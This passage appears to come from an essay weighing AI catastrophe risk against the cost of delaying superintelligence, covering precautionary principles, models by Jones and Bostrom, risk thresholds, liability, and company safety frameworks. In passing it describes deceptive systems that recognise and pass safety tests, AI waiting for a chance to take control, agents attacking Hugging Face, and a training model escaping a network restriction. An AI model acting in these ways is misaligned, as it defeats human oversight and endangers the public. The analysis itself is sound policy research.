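| There is a limit to how bad an outcome can be | Usually makes little difference | May remove the dominance of the tail |
| Estimates of future lives are too high | Hardly matters: expected deaths among people alive today are 400 million | May decide the case: expected deaths among people alive today are 8 |
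| No available policy would reduce the risk | Still applies | Still applies |

If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is one in a billion, it causes far fewer expected deaths than the 1,000 from ordinary failures in the opening example. It dominates only if future people count. Even then, the two would be roughly level under Thorstad's constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. With 10^16 future lives, the expected loss from the catastrophe would be ten thousand times that from ordinary failures.

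A reported chance of one in a billion is rarely the right figure to use, because the argument behind it may be flawed. In an example from Ord and colleagues, allowing for that possibility raises the total probability a thousandfold. A developer who wants to dismiss the risk as a case of Pascal's mugging first has to show that the probability is that small.

Even when a risk is large, one person's chance of affecting it can be tiny. A government that could reduce a 5% chance of catastrophe to 4% would be acting on an ordinary probability, much as it does when it regulates aircraft. A single donor or researcher might have only a one in a billion chance of making the difference, and spending a career on that chance because of the expected lives saved looks more like fanaticism. But voters and vaccine researchers can also have very small individual chances of making the difference, and if everyone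 ignored their own small contribution, the collective effort would not happen. The fanaticism objection is therefore much stronger against a project that is very unlikely to matter than against one person's share of an effort that would probably work.

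## Precaution and the cost of delay

A 5% chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on, but it does not determine what to do. People could build a superintelligence as soon as possible, wait until it is safer, or never build one. Each choice has its own dangers, so choosing among the three requires a decision rule.

### Three rules for one choice

Suppose that a superintelligence would either prevent every death or kill everyone at once, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. About 60 million people die each year. Counting only people now alive, the deaths over the next ten years would be:

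| Choice | If the system would work | If it would fail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 8 billion | 400 million |
| Refrain for ten years | 600 million | 600 million | 600 million |

An expected-value comparison favours building, as it would at any risk below 7.5%. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours refraining, because 600 million deaths are fewer than 8 billion. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before a serious harm is proven, and whether it forbids building depends on the version.

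Maximin ignores probability, so it would still favour refraining if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. It also cannot rank the options if both could end in everyone's death. For example, if we refrained, everyone might die in an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. With superintelligence, the second condition is the hardest to meet, because a person with a fatal disease, for example, may care a great deal about the gains it could bring.

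### Harm and ruin

A well-known precautionary principle comes from the 1990 Bergen Declaration by European ministers. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* quotes its rule that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't settle how much to do, so it could support a modest safety budget as easily as a ban.

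Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and their co-authors defend a much stronger version in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local and that people can recover from, but not for ruin, which is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. If an action might cause ruin, they think nobody should take it without being nearly certain that it is safe.

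They argue that repeated exposure to even a tiny chance of ruin eventually makes ruin certain, so people should treat any genuine risk of it "as if it were inevitable".

As with the half-life of control, this assumes that the exposures never stop, that the risk does not fall quickly, and that one success is no evidence about the next attempt. The argument has some force if every new model brings another risk of catastrophe. If one successful launch would end the risk, the same reasoning could favour launching. Suppose other technologies carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, and a superintelligence would remove that danger but has a 5% chance of killing everyone itself. Waiting a century to launch it would carry a risk of about 9.5% from those other technologies, compared with 5% from launching now.

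Taleb and his co-authors also argue that complete destruction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But if refraining from a risky action also carries some chance of extinction, both options have infinite expected harm, and the argument can't favor either one. They reply that nature's ordinary variations pose practically no risk of ruin, since the Earth has survived them for 3 billion years. That record doesn't show that the risk is low for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which a superintelligence might make less likely.

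Much also depends on which technologies count as threats of ruin. The paper calls for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which it treats as a global risk, but considers the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Decades of eating modified crops would not change that verdict, because the paper rejects past safety as evidence against ruin. If superintelligence could do what the first two steps of the argument claim, it fits the paper's category of ruinous threats better than crops do.

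### Can a precautionary principle be coherent?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market to prevent side effects may leave patients to die of the disease, and banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Superintelligence also carries risks either way, since building it might kill everyone and not building it might let people die whom it could have saved.

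Read replies that people must consider precaution "in the round". For example, staying at home forever to avoid traffic is not cautious, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. He also argues that when the possible benefit is small and the possible harm has no limit, people can decide without a detailed model. That may be right about greenhouse gases, but the possible benefit of superintelligence is not small.

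Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should consider the full expected loss from an unlikely disaster, including its knock-on effects on society, and may pay something extra as insurance. He also allows maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is extremely bad, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much or create a comparable danger. A short delay in building superintelligence could meet those conditions more easily than a permanent ban.

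The philosopher Orri Stefánsson questioned whether any such principle can be consistent. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), he proved impossibility results for two plausible versions, which show how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. As a rough illustration, if no ordinary benefit can justify any increase in the chance of catastrophe, people must give up almost everything. But if a large enough benefit can justify an increase of one in a billion, then 50 million such trades can justify an increase of 5 percentage points. Stefánsson notes that defenders of precaution could reject one of the conditions in his proofs.

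Daniel Steel is more optimistic. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat. This means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. This answers Sunstein's objection if at least one option passes. A permanent ban on superintelligence would fail if it left people exposed to an equally plausible threat of extinction. A delay of a few years while people worked on both dangers would probably pass, but Steel's test doesn't settle how long the delay should be.

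### What a year's delay costs

Suppose again that a superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year. No assumption about lives saved could favour speed much more than that. Waiting a year then costs 60 million lives, or 0.75% of the 8 billion people now alive. The delay pays if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (Slightly less is enough, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

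If a year's delay for safety work cut the risk from 5% to 4%, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation and lose 60 million. If it cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would save only 8 million and still lose 60 million. If the risk were already below 0.75%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the danger completely.

In the opening example, a year without the system would avoid 800,000 expected deaths from catastrophe, but on this assumption the system would prevent 75 times as many. The fact that tail risks dominate the harms of AI is therefore not enough to justify delay, because delay also means losing benefits.

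The threshold depends heavily on how many deaths a superintelligence would prevent and whose lives count.

| Deaths prevented a year | Lives at stake in the catastrophe | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 8 billion, everyone now alive | 1 in 133 (0.75 points) |
| 6 million | 8 billion | 1 in 1,330 |
| 600,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 13,300 |
| 60 million | About 1 trillion, with a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 17,000 |
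| 60 million | 10^16, over a billion years | 1 in 170 million |

Counting lives can also exaggerate the harm of delay. Many people who die each year are old. If a superintelligence cured diseases without reversing ageing, it might give each of them another ten years, whereas an average victim of the catastrophe would lose about 40.

Concern for future generations doesn't always favour waiting, because other dangers threaten them too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the risks that accumulate beforehand. In that model, people should wait as long as another year of safety work would raise their chance of surviving the launch by more than the year's other dangers would lower their chance of reaching it. If those dangers carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year and a superintelligence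 would remove them, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of launching by at least about 1 in 10,000, even with 10^16 lives at stake. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

A delay can also raise the risk if a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 5% risk, or wait a year and launch at 4%. A rival's system would carry a 15% risk, and whichever system comes first determines the outcome. With the 60 million deaths during that year counted, waiting is better only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 2.5%. Without them, the threshold is about 9%. If the year's work cut the careful developer's risk to 2%, the threshold would be about 17%, even with the deaths counted. A pause that bound both developers would avoid the problem, provided that neither cheated.

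### Growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) analyzes the trade-off in more detail. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, presented two models from the paper to Markus' Academy (2023), a lecture series at Princeton. In the first, a planner decides whether to use AI that could greatly increase growth but could also end humanity.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and consumption doesn't grow without it. Another year of AI is worth having if the extra 10% of consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of being alive, which is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at first. This multiple rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

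| How extra consumption loses value | Years of AI before stopping | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (a risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

Both planners expect the same growth and the same danger. They disagree only about how much a rich person gains from becoming even richer, but that difference leads one to accept about eight times as much risk as the other.

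Jones found, however, that people should accept relatively large risks if AI reduces mortality. Someone who has ten houses may care little about an eleventh, but still wants another 50 years of life. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model and finds that the case for accepting high risk weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

### How much to spend on safety

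Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

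In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and half of that is removable. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in about a third of them, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures accounts for future generations.

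The baseline result in this March 2025 draft is hard to reconcile with the value of life it uses. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. On the baseline assumptions, even spending all of the first year's output would cost $85,000 a person for a reduction in risk worth $25,000, so spending nothing would be better.

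The low return comes from the assumption about effectiveness, which is a guess. If spending the first $850 a person, 1% of a year's output, cut the risk from 1% to 0.95%, the reduction would be worth $5,000. Jones's argument therefore supports large spending if effective measures exist, but the draft does not establish that 8% or 16% of output is the right amount.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments about future generations go too far for a democratic government, because they would justify reducing existential risk even if that placed extreme burdens on people alive today.

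### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that sectors of the economy can adopt at different times while society learns how dangerous it is. They find that adoption should be gradual, and typically slower at first.

A hypothetical example shows the value of learning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology has a hidden flaw that permanently damages every sector using it. If ten sectors adopt it at once, the expected damage equals the loss of one sector. If one sector goes first, and any flaw would show up there before the others adopt, the expected damage is a tenth of that. The other nine lose only the benefits they would have had while waiting.

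Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when its possible damage is large and rises with its productivity. Companies will adopt it too quickly if they do not bear all of that damage. Applying the same rule to every sector would help but would generally not be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy in their analysis might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

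This model suits failures that people survive. Trying a medical AI in one hospital first can reveal a flaw before other hospitals adopt the system. But a superintelligence that escaped from the first hospital would harm the others too, and nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Gradual adoption could still help if weaker systems revealed the same flaw, but a system that waited for an opportunity to take control might reveal nothing during the trial.

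### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

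In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it works, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe x satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The result also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one today. Bostrom's second model lets safety work lower the risk each year, and a later version discounts each year of life by 3% compared with the year before. These are some of the best delays he calculates:

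| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years expected without a launch to about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately, compared with never launching, from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, that limit would rise to about 72%.

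Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to about 0.8% of the population a year. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay under his formula is eight months. Lowering the death rate to 0.75% lengthens it to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even a rate of 1% gives almost nine years. At a starting risk of 5%, launching at once is still best at all of these death rates.

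A more realistic version separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can finally study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves it. Another year would then remove only about half a percentage point, too little to justify the wait in this model or under the simple count of 60 million deaths a year. Bostrom's summary of this strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building AGI quickly and then taking more time to deploy it.

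The case for moving quickly before the pause depends on that burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes and does not claim to have measured. His model of safety testing also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. A deceptive system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and the pause would then provide false reassurance.

His moral assumption is just as important. In a footnote, he lets the chance of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest model would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Later versions make more allowance for risk aversion and for differences between people, but none counts the people who would never be born after an extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances.

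Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not on its own support any particular policy. In a note above the GreaterWrong version, he adds that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies may be only a few months apart, which would keep such a pause short.

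### Why the models disagree

Bostrom accepts high risks partly because he measures the benefit in years of life. Jones's planner accepts much less risk when AI only increases wealth and the value of extra wealth falls quickly, but more when AI also reduces mortality. A person who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing should therefore reject most of Bostrom's numbers, even if they share his moral views. Someone who counts future generations should also reject them, because on that view extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people now alive.

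Acemoglu and Lensman support slower adoption because it gives people time to learn about a danger before it becomes irreversible. Bostrom's case for short pauses also depends on learning, but he expects most of it to happen after AGI exists. Slowing down earlier is more valuable than he assumes if researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but it mainly leads to more deaths if they learn almost nothing until they have the real system.

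How fast safety work has to progress depends on the risk people start with. Under the assumption that a superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, and counting only people now alive, these are the smallest improvements that would justify waiting one year:

| Risk if launched now | Fall in that risk needed over the year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | Under 1% |

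A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should therefore delay only if safety research is about to make extraordinary progress, while almost any progress would justify delay for someone who puts it at 50%. Nobody has yet measured how much a year of safety research lowers that risk.

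## Safety thresholds, pauses and the burden of proof

People who disagree about how much a year of safety research is worth may still have to decide whether a particular system should run. If the evidence is too weak to show how dangerous the system is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The system will run if a government must prove it dangerous, but not if its developer must first prove it safe.

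### When one mistake is worse than the other

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that if one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, the burden of proof should fall on the people who risk making the more harmful one. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one could kill the patient. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse.

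A simple formula expresses the idea. If acting on a true warning would prevent the harm, people should act when the probability p that the warning is true satisfies:

p > C / (C + L)

Acting on an alarm is justified when the probability that it is true exceeds C/(C + L), where C is how bad it is to act on a false alarm and L is how bad it is to ignore a true one. If missing a heart attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, doctors should examine anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is above 1 in 1,001. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

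Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. He takes no side on how likely the doomsday is, but objects that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the fears of leading AI researchers so confidently. Major figures in the field disagree about whether to take the risk seriously, but Price thinks setting it aside requires a far stronger case than taking it seriously does.

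The probability of danger needed to justify a response depends on the response. Funding research into a danger costs little, so even a small probability justifies it. A ban can do much more harm by delaying the technology's benefits. If a superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, as assumed earlier, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.74% for a one-year ban, some 60,000 times the opening example's break-even chance of 1 in 8 million. Price's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for investigating the danger than for prohibiting the technology.

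### The *Challenger* launch

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official replied that he was "appalled" and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April.

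NASA had in effect required the engineers to prove the launch was dangerous. The crew had no means of escape, so by Price's reasoning the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove it was safe.

NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on a space shuttle flight. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years before it expected to lose one. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

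Price acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA at least had a procedure for hearing their warnings. The engineers were also asking for only a short delay, until the weather got warmer, whereas people who want to delay superintelligence until it is safe cannot say when that will be.

### How safe is an airliner?

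Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation as a target for AI. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species.

The comparison doesn't specify what counts as a flight, and the answer makes an enormous difference.

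| What counts as one flight | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launching one new system a year | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| A day of operation | About 1 in 27,000 | About 290,000 |
| An hour of operation | About 1 in 1,100 | About 7 million |

Even the first row allows far more harm than an ordinary flight. If a crash would kill 150 people, a flight with a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing has 0.000015 expected deaths.

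Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, that if tiny probabilities matter, his rule might seem to prohibit almost anything that someone claims could be disastrous enough. He admits that the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply is sound for anyone who accepts even the typical superforecaster's 0.38%. Relying on the people who raise the concern is less convincing, because researchers who choose to work on a danger are likely to have found it plausible already.

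Price answers the complaint that nobody has objective probabilities for AI by noting that NASA had not run large trials of its seals at freezing temperatures either. People often have to rely on rough expert estimates when doing nothing is also a choice.

### Numerical limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the explicit limits that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors with the rules emerging for AI.

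| Industry | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power, "unacceptable" risk | More than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for a member of the public, per plant and year |
| UK nuclear power, "broadly acceptable" risk | Less than a 1 in 1 million chance of death, per plant and year |

In many industries, operators must also make any risk between two such limits "as low as reasonably practicable". This typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics say this rule is vague and discourages innovation.

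None of these numbers transfers easily to superintelligence. The nuclear limits apply to the risk each individual faces. If a reactor exposes 100,000 people to a 1 in 1 million annual risk of death each, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the same individual risk means 8,000 expected deaths a year. Some regulators therefore set stricter limits for larger accidents. Suppose a rule allows an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years and requires larger accidents to be proportionally rarer. It would allow an accident that kills 8 billion people at most once in 800 billion years.

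The aviation limit is also hard to copy. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (Butler and Finelli made this point about its software), but engineers can estimate how often one will fail by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They can't do this for a neural network because they have no equivalent list of parts with known failure rates.

### From computing power to risk

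Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, so they would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm that people are willing to accept.

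They think risk thresholds are the best in principle but the hardest to apply. As a compromise, they suggest choosing an acceptable risk and using it to decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model enables a biological attack. It estimates a 1 in 10 chance that a dangerous group tries to use the model, and a 1 in 20 chance that such a group gets past the safeguards. The model stays within the limit only if it would give the group no more than a 2% chance of success, which the company can try to measure. If the group were twice as likely to get past the safeguards, the limit would fall to 1%.

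A company that sets its risk limit in advance is less free to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable, but it then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that these numbers inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, since the public bears most of the risk.

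Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly used capabilities to decide what was acceptable. Many also relied on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but chose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, the total risk can build up unnoticed. Ten companies could each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and call it negligible, although together they would have added about 1 in 1,000.

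### A standard that the evidence cannot meet

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1 million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer has run 3,000 trials without a failure. By the rule of three, those trials support an upper bound on that risk of only 1 in 1,000.

The regulator could refuse permission, but the developer would then need about 3 million clean trials, and even those might reveal nothing about a system that was waiting for an opportunity. A standard that no evidence could satisfy is a ban, and the people who wrote it should have to defend it as one.

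If the regulator accepted the gap, the system could run. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 8 million deaths, a thousand times what the standard allows. That might be defensible if waiting would do even more harm, but the regulator should then say that it has replaced its standard with a weaker one.

The remaining option is to reduce the possible damage. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure meets the limit of 8,000 expected deaths if a failure can kill no more than 8 million people. Developers could restrict the system's capability by leaving out dangerous skills, its access by keeping it off the internet, or its scale by running only a few copies. These restrictions can fail too. If they keep the death toll to 1 million when they hold, contained failures account for about 1,000 expected deaths, which leaves 7,000 for the cases in which the restrictions fail and everyone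 dies. To meet the limit, the restrictions must fail in no more than about 1 of every 1,100 system failures.

This helps the developer, because two claims at about one in a thousand are much easier to support than one claim at one in a million. But the limits have to hold against a system that has already gone wrong, and a hostile system would try to break them, so testing them only with well-behaved systems would measure the wrong failure rate. The limits also make the system less useful, which removes some of the benefits that justified building it.

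### Why liability deters poorly

Governments could instead let developers decide for themselves and make them pay for any harm. This can work well for ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a reason to buy every safety measure that costs less than the damage it prevents.

The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost $80,000 trillion. A safety measure that lowered its probability by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $8 trillion to society, but it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $100 million, even if a court survived to award damages. If the measure cost $1 billion, liability would give the developer no reason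 to buy it.

Smaller disasters can also bankrupt a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest companies might be able to pay for that, but a start-up could not.

Compulsory insurance would help up to the point at which the insurer also goes bankrupt. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay while they still can. That depends on small accidents happening first, so liability is more useful alongside safety rules than instead of them. Amodei's later proposals for legislation combine the two. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules, according to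 InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Who has to show what

Current policies and proposals place the burden of proof in very different places.

| Measure | Who must show what | What happens if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Supporters of development must win broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Development stays prohibited |
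| OpenAI's safety reviews | The company must satisfy its own reviewers that the safeguards are sufficient | The model does not advance to the next stage |
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy | Anthropic assesses its own risks and safeguards | It may continue if it has no significant lead over a competitor |
| White House accord | Companies answer to internal controls and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
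| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission can intervene |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government must convince a judge that a serious risk is imminent | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Developers must assess risks and pass tests by the government or licensed outsiders | Regulators may block training or release |

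The October 2025 statement comes closest to Price's reasoning, but it treats a measure with large drawbacks as if they were small. Researchers who cannot agree whether the risk is 1% or 90% may never reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe, so its prohibition could last indefinitely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

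### Companies that judge themselves

Before the incidents of 2026, OpenAI set conditions for its own models in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A system with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A system with "Critical" capability, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

OpenAI's pauses show what such conditions can mean in practice. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the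 internet. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI lost time and money to these pauses, so they were meaningful, but they came after something had gone wrong. A rule that placed the burden of proof on developers would have required evidence of safety before training began.

OpenAI moved towards such a rule on September 28 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the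 documentation, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert, the run would stop automatically.

Giving each reviewer a veto protects against one careless or ambitious manager. It does much less if all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken test results. The reviewers also all work for the company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use.

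OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) extends the idea to a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then by the public. The company says it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures reduce the possible damage without requiring proof that the model is safe. Stopping output within 35 seconds may be fast enough to contain a model that is slowly probing a network, but not one that has already copied itself elsewhere.

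A company can change the conditions it sets for itself, as Anthropic has done. In 2023 it promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

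There is a serious reason for that exception, since a pause may not reduce total risk if a less careful rival takes the lead. But the exception also means the safeguard may fail when competition is fiercest.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's September essay asks developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models, he argues, can teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

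1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

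Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed later that month, recommends similar outside checks. But the accord is voluntary, and according to InfoCom, Amodei has since argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

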